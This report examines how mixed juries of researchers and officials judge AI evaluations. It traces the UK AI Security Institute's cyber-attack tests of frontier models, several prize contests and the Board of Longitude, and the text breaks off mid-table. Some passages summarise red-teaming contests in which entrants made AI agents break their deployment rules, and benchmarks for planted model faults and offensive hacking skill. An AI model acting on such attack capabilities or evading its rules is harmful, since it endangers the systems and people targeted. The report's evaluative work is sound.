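# How mixed technical and political juries judge AI evaluation work

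## What do these juries judge, and who sits on them?

An AI evaluation is a test, experiment or audit meant to show what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to people. The companies that build AI models evaluate them before release. Government institutes, universities and private laboratories also evaluate them. An organisation that tests a model it did not develop, or checks the developer's claims about it, is a third-party evaluator. Much of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

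AI evaluations vary in quality, so other groups judge them. Prize juries reward promising tests and auditing tools, standards committees set out how testing should be done, and advisory panels tell governments what the results so far show. Some of these groups consist only of researchers, while others, which this report calls mixed panels, also include politicians, officials, diplomats or regulators. Following one evaluation from beginning to end can show what the members of a mixed panel might disagree about.

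### From a question to a decision

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body for frontier models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The report starts from the broad question of how good this new Anthropic model is at attacking computer systems.

Even choosing which risks to test involved judgment. The AI Security Institute explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that it concentrated on risks with the greatest potential for harm and on areas where government has special expertise, such as national security. It also drew on the interim edition of what became the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned, so an advisory panel had some influence on the choice before anyone wrote a test.

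No test can answer a question that broad, so somebody has to narrow it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define in advance the specific ability they want to measure, which it calls the "measurement construct". The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union. The UK institute already had exercises for single hacking skills, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level ones. But real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines, so the construct here was the ability to carry out a whole attack without help.

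Test items are the individual problems that the model faces. In this case there was one long problem, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. The network's designers chose not to include defenders or to penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm in a real network.

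Before scoring a model, evaluators must decide how hard to push it. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Performance was still improving at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a better score. Evaluators may also adjust their instructions to get the best out of a model. The International Network advises them to do this on different items from those used for the reported score, and counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes.

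Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A headline writer could accurately report Mythos Preview's result as 30% (complete attacks) or 69% (steps). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses another count for the same network, dividing the steps into nine groups and giving credit for each group the model completes.

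The finding is the claim that an evaluation supports, as distinct from the raw score. The institute found that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it has network access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The number 22 does not determine which systems count as "weakly defended". People decided that by comparing the simulated network with real ones, and others could have decided differently. Written guidance on such judgments varies. The International Network put the interpretation of results outside the scope of its guide, while NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement of a US government draft in January 2026, lists analysis and reporting as one of the draft's three main parts.

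Officials then act on the finding. On 15 April 2026, two British ministers told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that the institute had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate, and follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency. Six days later, an official at the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services about the same results. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), she described the model as "incrementally more capable", though she also saw a clear escalation. Neither adverb appears in the institute's own account, which has "a step up" and, for the multi-step simulations, "significant improvement".

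Reports of a result can also leave out its conditions. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from an earlier figure of eight. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, estimated that as of February the length of task that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months. That figure holds for one narrow set of cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute had timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Leaving out any single model changed the figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The ministers may have had newer data that included Mythos Preview, but they gave readers the number without any of the conditions.

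The Georgetown University research centre CSET described a more general form of the problem in 2025, after a workshop on red-teaming for academics, officials and company staff. In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make a model misbehave. This can prove that a weakness exists but not that the model has none, yet people often take "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. CSET also observed that a company chooses its testers and what they try based on its guesses about how its model will affect the world. A harm that nobody on the team thought of goes untested, and the absence of a bad result then looks like evidence that the model is safe.

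### Validity and reliability

Most of what can go wrong between the score and the finding is a problem of construct validity or external validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept its finding is about. The AI Security Institute had a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", for attacks on operational technology, the equipment that runs industrial plant. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network and failed to complete it. As the institute pointed out, this failure is poor evidence that the model cannot attack industrial equipment. External validity is the degree to which results hold outside the test environment, which is in doubt for The Last Ones because it had no defenders.

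Reliability is the degree to which a repeated test, or a second judge, gives the same answer. Suppose that Mythos Preview's true chance of finishing The Last Ones is 3 in 10. An evaluator who ran one attempt would report failure seven times out of ten, and one who ran five would see all five fail about one time in six. Even ten attempts are not many. In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the earlier rate. Two equally able versions could easily differ by that much through luck (Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives p = 0.37). A firmer sign of progress is that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

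Second judges matter most when a test has no fixed answer key. Evaluators now often have one language model grade another's answers, and the International Network advises them to compare a sample of those grades with human judgments.

Even a very reliable test may not be valid. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports on the institute's hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was on watch. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards. The twelve successes show a large jump in ability, but they are weaker evidence of what a member of the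 public could do to a guarded company with the released product.

The authorities acted before that gap closed, and they had reasons to. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC says that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the agency's message as a call to reassess defences now. A premature warning does little harm, but the same twelve attempts would have to provide stronger evidence to justify releasing a model or forbidding its release.

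### Technical and political members

Technical members sit on a panel because of their skill in building, testing or measuring AI systems. Political members sit on it because of current or past public office, government service, or nomination by a government or party.

The definitions depend on why a juror was chosen, but some jurors are still hard to classify. A government's chief scientist may have both thirty years of laboratory work and a minister's nomination. A former legislator with a university post looks like an academic in the list of jurors, though the organisers may have chosen them for their years in parliament. Organisers do not always explain why they chose someone who qualifies on both counts, so a count of scientists and politicians is only a rough guide to a jury's makeup.

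Not everyone on a panel has a vote. A panel may have advisers who comment on drafts, or a chair who runs the discussion and leaves the verdict to others. Standards work formalises this distinction. According to the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, national standards bodies are the members, and other international organisations, governmental and non-governmental, take part "in liaison". Liaison organisations can speak and send comments but cannot vote.

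### Three kinds of body, and why none of them certifies

The three kinds of body are easier to tell apart by their inputs and outputs than by their names, because people use "panel", "committee" and "jury" loosely.

A prize jury receives entries and ranks them. The Stanford AI Audit Challenge, a competition for tools that audit AI systems, had such a jury. A standards committee receives a draft with comments and approves a text, usually by consensus. In standards work, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition, and it need not be unanimous. An advisory panel receives research and test results, often hundreds of them, and issues an assessment of what they show. The best-known such assessment is the International AI Safety Report.

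None of these outputs is a certification, which is a formal statement by an authorised body that something meets a stated requirement. The ISO/IEC definition is more technical but has the same parts: a requirement, an object it applies to, a decision that the object fulfils it, and a third party's statement to that effect. A prize ranking lacks the requirement, because it only compares entries with one another, so the best entry wins even in a weak year. A standard supplies a requirement, but approving its text does not involve checking anyone's test against it. An assessment is a review of the evidence on a subject, without a decision on whether any particular object passes or fails.

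Accreditation is the formal recognition that a body is competent to test, audit or certify. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it also covers the body's impartiality and the consistency of its work.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. The examples of user representatives include regulators who protect consumers, so a regulator that approves an AI model on the public's behalf would be a second party. The vocabulary has no name for the statement that a second party issues. Ordinary usage is looser, and a regulator with the legal power to approve something counts as an authorised body under the plain definition above.

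### Four things a certificate could cover

The phrase "a certified evaluation" is ambiguous because a certificate can apply to an organisation, a process, a claim or several other things. Four of these are worth distinguishing for AI evaluations, and the Mythos Preview case shows how different they are.

| Object | What a certificate would state | In the Mythos Preview case |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | This organisation is competent and impartial | The institute is fit to run cyber tests |
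| The method | This test measures what it should, and repeats well | The Last Ones is a sound test of attacks on weakly defended networks |
| The result | The evaluator followed the method, and the finding fits the score | The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which supports the limited finding |
| The decision | This action meets a stated rule, given the result | The ministers' warning met a published rule for when to warn businesses |

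Accreditation, as standards bodies use the term, certifies the evaluator. A competent, accredited laboratory can still pick a poor test. A certificate for the method doesn't show that anyone ran the test properly on a given day. The setup error in December would matter to a certificate for that result, but might not affect one for the design of the simulated network.

The two parts of the result need different kinds of checking. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, verification confirms that a claim about past events is true, and validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An outsider with the logs can verify that 3 of 10 attempts succeeded. The finding that the model could attack a certain class of real companies is about events that have not happened, so an outsider can at most call it plausible. A certificate for the result would also have to name the exact version of the model,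 because the institute's estimate changed between April and May with a newer version under the same name.

Certifying the decision is the most demanding of the four because it needs a rule written beforehand. In 2024 the AI Security Institute was working towards one. It wanted to set capability thresholds, levels of ability that should trigger protective action, and to define in advance which test results would count as crossing them. In the same document, it judged the science too young for evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. That doubt concerns the last row of the table. A body that fully shared it could still accredit a laboratory or confirm that a laboratory had reported its scores correctly.

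## How have mixed prize juries judged tests and audits?

Prize contests have a fuller public record than most judging of AI evaluations, because organisers usually publish their criteria before anyone enters and the winners afterwards, though rarely each juror's scores. Politicians and officials have taken part in several contests, but mostly as founders, advisers and backers with no known vote. The clearest exception is a 2025 contest in which government testers ruled on appeals.

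### Stanford's search for audit tools

The Stanford AI Audit Challenge of 2022–23 grew out of workshops on AI governance that the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute held with the Rockefeller Foundation in spring 2021. According to the institute's *New AI Audit Challenge seeks designs for detecting bias in AI systems*, one group wanted better techniques for auditing AI systems and decided that a contest would attract the most varied designers. The foundation then gave Stanford $109,659 to develop one. The grant was meant to help people understand the potential harm of new AI tools and to inform regulation, according to the foundation's grant record, *The Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University 2021*.

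Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and its Cyber Policy Center ran the contest. An audit here meant a check on whether an AI system illegally discriminates against people, for instance by race, sex or religion. Teams could enter software, datasets or models that helped people make such checks. The *HAI 2023 Annual Report* (2023) puts the prize fund at $71,000. The three chairs were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford; and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician who had spent ten years in the European Parliament.

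Stanford HAI's launch announcement of July 2022, *Stanford Launches AI Audit Challenge*, promised $25,000 to each of two first-place winners, with further awards for second and third place. It named three jurors: Deborah Raji, a fellow at Mozilla; Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute; and William Isaac, a research scientist at DeepMind. A separate advisory board would support the entrants. Its members included Safiya Noble, a professor at UCLA, and Eileen Donahoe, a former US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council. Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who directed the Toronto centre, said she was also a member.

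The three named jurors were all researchers, while the two people with a political or diplomatic past chaired and advised. There may have been other jurors, since the announcement introduced the three with the word "including". It is also unclear who chose the winners. The organisers wrote on the contest's website, Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge*, that after examination by the "independent jury", "we have made the decision" to recognise four entries. Elsewhere on the same page, "we" refers to academics, policymakers, programmers and technologists. The jury may have chosen the winners and the organisers may have worded the result loosely. But if the jury only made recommendations and the organisers decided, Schaake may have had a say in the result even though she was not a juror.

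Advisers could also influence the result before judging. Entrants could improve their work in workshops and get advice on how AI models interact with legal obligations. An adviser who persuades a team to test for something a court would recognise as discrimination may affect the team's chances more than a juror who gives it one extra point.

A juror chosen for technical skill could also have views on policy. Before the contest, Raji had already worked out what regulators should do with good audits. In 2021 she proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents, guaranteed access to data for outside auditors, and an oversight board to certify those auditors, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*.

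### Eight criteria, and one that was missing

The website listed eight criteria for scoring entries but gave no maximum scores or weights, which can greatly affect the result. Stanford did not group the criteria, so the division below into technical and policy criteria is one reasonable reading.

| Criterion | What jurors had to judge | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Replicability | Whether other users get the same results from the same systems | Technical |
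| Documentation | How well the team explains its findings | Technical |
| Scalability | Whether the tool works at scale or in other contexts | Mostly technical |
| Insights | What people learned by using the tool | Both |
| Ease of use | Whether the target audience can use it | Mostly policy |
| Alignment | How well the audit fits legal and policy needs | Policy |
| Impact | How many people would benefit | Policy |
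| Sustainability | Whether the tool is financially and environmentally sustainable | Mostly policy |

Ease of use can be read as a policy criterion, because the intended users were regulators, civil society groups and journalists, who needed tools that non-programmers could run. On that reading, four of the eight criteria lean towards policy and three towards technical quality. The jury of researchers was therefore scoring entries on criteria that reflected officials' needs at least as much as technical quality. This gave whoever wrote the criteria more influence over the contest than the jurors' job titles suggest.

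None of the eight criteria directly covers validity, and replicability covers only reliability. One finalist's work shows how an invalid tool could still have scored well. Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge 2023 Finalists* describes, along with 18 others, a tool for checking predictions for fairness, built by a team led by Siân Carey of the University of Leeds. The tool lets users allow for differences they should expect, such as the higher rate of throat cancer in men. Without that feature, it might report an accurate cancer model as biased against one sex, even if it were well documented, worked at any scale and was welcomed by a regulator. Jurors could still have marked such a tool down under "insights" because a false result teaches nothing, but the criterion did not require them to.

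Later checklists are longer and more technical. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark* lists 14 criteria for the design of a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), 11 for its implementation, 19 for its documentation and 3 for its maintenance. Many cover facts that two jurors could check and agree on, such as whether domain experts took part or whether the evaluation script is available. This should make jurors' scores more consistent, but it is less certain to make them more valid, since experts can help design a poor test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, 2026) still lists weak measurement validity among the faults of safety benchmarks, and offers another checklist to help.

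### Four winners and no first place

Entries closed in October 2022. Nineteen became finalists and four won. The organisers had promised a ranking, but instead gave what they called "horizontal awards", meaning that none stood above another, and each had its own title. Stanford HAI's *Advancing AI Audit* (2023), the programme of the June 2023 showcase, lists which winner received each title.

The Award for the Greatest Potential went to Auditbot, built by Neal Lathia of Monzo, a British bank. Each week it sent an open dataset to Google's sentiment service, which labels the mood of a text, and published how accurate the labels were. Anyone could then see whether the underlying model had changed. From October to December 2022 it found no improvement or decline. This is useful, but it concerns accuracy over time, and the contest had asked for tests of illegal discrimination. The award's name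 suggests that the jury was rewarding what the same design could do with other datasets and other companies' models.

Ceteris Paribus, from a team at Stanford, won the award for Most Promising for Auditing LLMs (large language models). A user names a topic and some protected groups, and the tool searches for cases in which a model discriminates against them. The user keeps the interesting examples and rejects the irrelevant ones, and the tool then searches for more like those kept. Users don't need to program. The method is well suited to proving that a model can discriminate, but not to measuring how often it does, because the tool and the user both look for bad cases. A regulator who wanted to compare two models would need a different test with a fixed set of questions.

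A third award, for the entry "Most Innovative and Empowering to the Public", went to End-User Audits, by Michelle Lam and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania. They started from the premise that experts test only for problems that occur to them. Their tool, IndieLabel, asks an ordinary user to label a small number of online comments, predicts how that person would label thousands more, and shows where the predictions differ from the decisions of a system that detects toxic comments. In a trial, people without technical training found problems that formal audits had already reported. They also found less familiar problems, in that the system missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that the groups concerned had reclaimed. The overlap with formal audits is some evidence that the method is valid. But most of the opinions in such an audit are predictions, so someone would need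 to check how often users agree with the labels the tool assigns to them.

HateCheck, by Paul Röttger, Hannah Rose Kirk and Bertie Vidgen at Oxford, won the award for Best Holistic Evaluation and Benchmarking. It tests models that detect hate speech, using more than 36,000 test cases in 11 languages. Developers usually tested such models on a sample of ordinary data and reported one accuracy figure, which hides particular weaknesses. HateCheck tests separate functions, including detecting hate expressed with emoji and identifying harmless sentences that resemble hate. Of the four winners, it is the closest to a conventional scientific test, and its papers had already been peer reviewed.

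Some of the finalists that lost were closer to the daily work of compliance. Credo AI offered "policy packs", sets of standard controls companies could apply to their systems and report on. An IBM team built a platform to carry an audit report from data scientists to outside certifiers and regulators. A Dutch group, Algorithm Audit, combined a statistical scan for bias with a commission of four academics and two civil society organisations, who decided whether the differences it found were justified. This procedure directly addresses how to get from a score to a finding. In their test case, a system for detecting disinformation, the commission judged the risk of indirect discrimination to be low and the differences justifiable under certain conditions. The preference for research tools is unsurprising in a jury of researchers, but these entries may have done worse on ease of use or replicability,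 and there is no way to tell without the jury's scores.

Stanford HAI's awards page gives no scores, no count of votes and no reason for dropping the ranking. Several explanations fit what is public.

The simplest explanation is that the entries were too different to rank. A weekly monitor, a search tool, a method for the public and a fixed benchmark do separate jobs, so ranking them by their total score on eight criteria would have meant little. The award titles support this, since each describes a different strength. Less flatteringly, the jurors may have thought that no entry deserved to be called the best audit tool of the year. The titles support this too, since "greatest potential" and "most promising" describe unfinished work.

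A change in fashion probably played some part too. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after entries closed. Three finalists' descriptions mention it, so teams must have written or revised them after the deadline. By June 2023 one of the four awards was specifically for auditing language models, a category that was not in the launch announcement. Finally, separate titles may have been a compromise between jurors with different favourites, or between jurors and organisers. This explanation would be the most interesting for the study of mixed panels, but it has the least evidence. Gupta and Isaac joined a discussion of lessons from the contest at the showcase, but the published programme does not record their views.

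The change made the verdict harder for a regulator to use when choosing a tool. A ranking could show which entry the jurors trusted most, but four unranked titles only describe the tools, as their own descriptions already do.

There was also a possible conflict of interest, because HAI was judging its own colleagues' work. James Landay, who co-wrote *End-User Audits*, became HAI's vice director in the period that its annual report covers. The eligibility rules on the website excluded only public administrations. Stanford researchers led five of the 19 finalists and two of the four winners. That isn't in itself a sign of favouritism, because drawing four finalists at random would produce two or more Stanford winners about 27% of the time. But outsiders would still have reason to ask which jurors withdrew from which decisions. Other organisers have used stricter rules. For a contest to write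 exam questions for AI models, the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* barred employees of the sponsor and the organisers from winning.

### SafeBench and its researchers

The SafeBench contest is a useful comparison because its jury had no political members. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, opened it in March 2024 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, for new benchmarks that measure AI safety. The announcement, Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes*, named all four judges: Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Bo Li of the University of Chicago, Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme, and Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director.

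The jurors judged nearly a hundred entries on three criteria. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* lists these as the clarity of the safety assessment, the potential benefit of progress on the benchmark, and how easy the measurements are to evaluate. None of these matches Stanford's "alignment with legal and policy needs" or mentions whether a journalist or regulator could run the test. But the potential benefit of progress is a judgment about the future of AI, and technical experts could disagree about it as widely as politicians could.

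SafeBench awarded the prizes it had announced, three of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Sorting winners into two tiers is easier for a jury than ranking them strictly from one to eight, and it is similar to Stanford's original plan, which had two equal first places. The SafeBench winners also varied a good deal, and included tests of hacking skill, of hidden faults planted in a model, of a model's knowledge of its own situation, and of its ability to correct errors in biology protocols. The variety of Stanford's entries therefore did not by itself make its original plan impossible. However, all eight SafeBench winners were benchmarks, while Stanford's jury had to compare a benchmark with other kinds of software.

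The centre's stated reasons for awarding the first prizes do not match its criteria. It praised the three top entries for their applicability to frontier models, their relevance to current safety problems and their use of large datasets. Dataset size was not among the published criteria, and it does not explain the result. Cybench, which won a first prize, has 40 professional hacking tasks, while the Situational Awareness Dataset, which won a second prize, has more than 13,000 questions. A hacking task can take many steps, so an evaluator may learn more from 40 of them than from thousands of short questions. That would have been a better reason than dataset size, but the centre did not give it. The newsletter's writer may have summarised the jury's discussion in a hurry. Even an all-technical jury with three short criteria can leave the losers unsure what they should have done differently.

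The jury had to make a hard technical judgment about one requirement, that entries clearly separate safety from capabilities so that the prize would not reward general progress in AI. A more capable model usually does better on almost every test, and developers can then present the improvement as progress in safety. Yet Cybench measures a capability, and so does CVE-Bench, a winner that tests whether AI agents can exploit real flaws in web applications. The jury must have accepted that a test of a dangerous ability counts as a safety benchmark if readers treat a high score as a warning. That reading of the rule is defensible, but a stricter jury could have rejected both benchmarks.

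According to the newsletter, the UK and US government AI testing institutes had already used Cybench, as had Anthropic. Such adoption is independent evidence that a benchmark is useful, and in some ways better evidence than a prize, because the institutes had to spend their own time on it. Adoption also helps entries that arrive early and suit the needs of a few large testers.

The jurors knew one another's work, and Hendrycks had written papers with both Kolter and Li, as the Center for AI Safety's *Work overview* shows. This is hard to avoid in a small field, but four people who have collaborated are likely to share a view of which risks matter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four strangers. An official from another background might have judged the code less well but asked a question that none of the four would think of.

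### Regulators as partners

The UK's Fairness Innovation Challenge involved regulators much more closely. The government opened it in October 2023, offering up to £400,000 for ways to detect and reduce bias in AI systems. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination, backed it. In 2024, four projects in healthcare, finance, recruitment and higher education won funding.

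They mainly helped teams with the law. A technical team may want to correct a hiring model by collecting applicants' ethnicity, which raises questions of data protection, or by setting different thresholds for different groups, which may itself be unlawful discrimination. A tool can therefore succeed by its statistical measure and still be impossible to use. Stanford's jurors had to estimate "alignment" with legal needs for many countries at once, whereas the British teams could ask the bodies that enforce the rules.

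The comparison has limits, because the British winners received grants for work they had not yet done. Assessors of a proposal can judge whether the plan is sensible and the team capable, but not whether the results replicate. A regulator that helped shape a tool is also not an ideal judge of it later, when a company offers the tool's output as proof that it has obeyed the law.

### Who rules on a disputed success?

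In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an American AI security company, ran a contest in which government testers helped with the judging. Entrants tried to make AI agents, models that use tools and act on their own, break their deployment rules. They submitted about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and the judges accepted more than 60,000 as successes. The contest relied on automated judging because there were too many attempts for a jury to read. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, helped calibrate the automated judging and heard appeals.

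Calibration here means adjusting the software until it agrees well enough with human rulings on a sample of cases. With numbers like these, small errors matter. If the software wrongly accepted only 1% of the failed attempts, it would add about 17,000 false successes, more than a quarter of the total.

Appeals by entrants can't correct a wrongly accepted attempt, because an entrant with an undeserved success will keep quiet. Only rejected entrants have reason to complain, so appeals push the number of successes up. To produce a trustworthy total, a contest also needs to have someone check a random sample of accepted attempts, or to give the models' developers a right of appeal. Appeals by entrants may be enough if the purpose is only to share out prize money fairly.

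The institutes' staff are hard to classify as technical or political members. They work for governments but took part because their job is to test AI models. They also had no product in the contest and could not win a prize, which made them more credible referees than the developers or the entrants. In the Center for AI Safety's exam-question contest, by contrast, the two organisers judged the submissions themselves and all decisions were final. This takes less work, and the stakes are low for a single exam question, but an entrant with a good objection cannot appeal.

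The problem of referees was sharper in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge of August 2025, which offered $500,000 for undiscovered faults in gpt-oss-20b, a model the company had released for anyone to download. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by the prize-winner ndurner, reports over 600 entries and a jury drawn from frontier AI companies. OpenAI had set the topics, the format for reporting faults and the judging criteria.

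Critics object that this let the organiser decide what counted as evidence against its own product. An entrant who documented a harm outside the listed topics, or one that takes months of ordinary use to appear, had little chance of a prize, however thorough the work. The public would then see only the faults that the company was prepared to recognise. Jurors from rival companies gain nothing by hiding OpenAI's mistakes, so they offer some protection against favouritism. They are less likely to catch what the whole industry overlooks, because their companies have similar products and similar reasons to prefer faults that a developer can fix.

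The criticism has less force here than it would for most models, because OpenAI controlled the prizes but not the evidence. Anyone could download gpt-oss-20b, repeat an entrant's test and publish a result that the jury had ignored. If people can reach a model only through its developer's own service, a developer that runs the contest can also limit what testers can try, and a losing entrant may be unable to show that the jury was wrong.

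### The Board of Longitude

All these contests asked jurors to compare entries with one another. Britain's Longitude Act of 1714 instead set a numerical target for navigation methods and gave the decision to a jury in which both politicians and scientists voted. The dispute that followed was about whether a successful test had proved what it seemed to prove.

Sailors could find their latitude from the sun or stars but had no good way to find their longitude. Parliament offered £10,000 for a method accurate to within one degree on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. The judges, who became known as the Board of Longitude, included the Speaker of the House of Commons, the head of the Admiralty, several admirals, the president of the Royal Society, the Astronomer Royal and professors from Oxford and Cambridge.

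One way to find longitude at sea is to carry a clock set to the time at home and compare it with local time. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so the difference between the two times gives the longitude. A clock error of four seconds puts the longitude off by a sixtieth of a degree. The top prize required accuracy within half a degree, so the clock could be off by at most two minutes over the whole voyage. That is about three seconds a day for six weeks, which no clock in 1714 could achieve at sea.

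John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, spent decades on the problem of finding longitude at sea. His son William took his fourth sea timekeeper, a large watch now called H4, to Jamaica in 1761. On arrival it was 5.1 seconds slow after 81 days, an error of about one and a quarter minutes of arc, which was less than a twentieth of what the top prize allowed.

The Board refused to accept this as proof. Nobody knew the longitude of Jamaica well enough to check so small an error, and one good result might have been luck. Harrison's figure also relied on a correction, which assumed that the watch lost a steady 2⅔ seconds a day, or 216 seconds over the trial. Without that correction, the watch was about 221 seconds slow, or 55 minutes of arc, which would have met the standard only for the £10,000 prize. Correcting for a steady rate is sound if the rate is fixed in advance, but choosing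 the rate after the voyage can make any regular clock look very accurate.

A second trial, in 1764, dealt with most of these doubts. William Harrison declared the watch's rate before he sailed, and the Board sent two astronomers, Nevil Maskelyne and Charles Green, to determine the longitude of Barbados by observing Jupiter's moons. After 47 days the watch was wrong by 39.2 seconds, which is just under 10 minutes of arc and just under a third of the permitted error. The error was larger than in the first trial, but the result was much better evidence. Early in 1765 the Board agreed that the watch had stayed within the error limit for the top prize.

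The Board of Longitude still would not pay the full sum. The Act required a method that was "practicable and useful at sea", and the commissioners argued that one watch, which only its maker understood, was not yet a method. At their request, Parliament passed a new Act in 1765. Harrison would get half of the £20,000 once he explained how the watch worked, and the other half once copies proved as good. That August he took the watch, H4, apart in front of a committee and received £7,500, the rest of the first half after an earlier advance.

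Harrison thought, with some justification, that the Board had changed the rules after he had won. The 1714 Act specified the allowed error to the minute of arc and never mentioned copies. But the navy had hundreds of ships, so after the sea trials showed that Harrison's watch was accurate, it was reasonable for the Board to ask whether other watches of its kind could be accurate too. If the commissioners had explained in 1714 what they would accept as "practicable and useful", both sides could have argued about the standard before anyone had a prize at stake.

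Harrison also complained about Maskelyne, an astronomer who had worked on a rival method that used the position of the moon. In 1765 Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal, which made him one of the judges. He then tested Harrison's watch, H4, at Greenwich for ten months and reported that it could not be relied on to stay within one degree of longitude on a six-week voyage. Harrison accused him of bias and blamed the watch's results on rough treatment. Maskelyne was one of the few people in Britain competent to run the test, but he had gained that competence through work that gave him an interest in the result. Today's AI juries recruit from a similarly small group of experts.

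The parallel is also weaker because an AI jury may disagree about the measurement as well as its meaning. Once astronomers had determined the longitude of Barbados, every member of the Board could agree on the watch's error, even if they disagreed about what it proved. An AI jury has no equivalent way to establish the true amount of discrimination in a hiring system.

The watchmaker Larcum Kendall finished a copy of H4 in 1769, but the Board wanted further copies from Harrison himself, who was in his late seventies. He made one more watch, and in 1772 George III had it tested at his private observatory, where it did well. The Board gave no weight to a trial it had not ordered. Harrison then petitioned Parliament, which granted him £8,750 in June 1773. Parliament decided without hearing from Captain James Cook, who was in the Pacific with Kendall's copy and praised it highly when he came home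 in 1775.

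## Do technical and political members look for different things in a finding?

The Board of Longitude agreed on how inaccurate Harrison's watch had been but disagreed about what that proved. Members of an AI panel can likewise accept the result of a small experiment and still argue over what it shows.

In an invented example, 80 people without training attempt a risky laboratory task. Of the 40 who may use an AI model, 24 finish (60%). Of the 40 who have only ordinary internet search, 18 finish (45%). Luck could account for much of this difference of 15 percentage points because the groups are small. Statisticians measure the role of luck with the standard error, here √(0.6 × 0.4/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40), or about 11 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to 37 points, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

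One panel member concludes that the study did not show an effect, and another concludes that it did not rule out a large one. Both are right, because the interval includes zero, which would mean that the model doesn't help, and 37 points, which would mean that it raises a novice's chance of success from 45% to 82%.

The two members have different decisions in mind. "No effect shown" is the right answer for a journal editor who wants to keep false discoveries out of print. Editors who insist on 95% confidence accept that they will reject many real effects. If the true difference were 15 points, a study of this size would miss significance nearly three times in four. Reducing that to one in five would take about 170 people in each group. For someone deciding whether to treat the model as harmless, the right answer is "large effect not excluded." For a reader who began with no idea of the effect,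 the data leave about a 9% chance that the model gives no help and about a one-in-three chance that it adds more than 20 points.

Scientists won't necessarily prefer the first answer, or politicians the second. A minister who hopes to attract AI companies has reason to like "no effect shown", and a biologist who knows what the task could lead to may insist on the other answer. Researchers have tested whether the two groups read evidence differently, using results about schools, housing and roads, but not AI evaluations.

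### How much precision is worth

In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked 172 people to choose between pairs of hypothetical programmes for raising school enrolment. About half were government officials from low- and middle-income countries, and the rest worked for aid agencies and development banks. Nearly all were attending workshops on how to evaluate programmes, so they were probably more receptive to evidence than most of their colleagues.

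Each programme came with a study. The researchers varied the study's method, its location, the effect it found (0, 5 or 10 percentage points), the width of its confidence interval (1 or 10 points either way) and whether a local expert recommended the programme. They used the choices to work out how much estimated effect people would give up to get each feature.

| Feature of the programme | Officials would give up | Agency staff would give up |
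|---|---|---|
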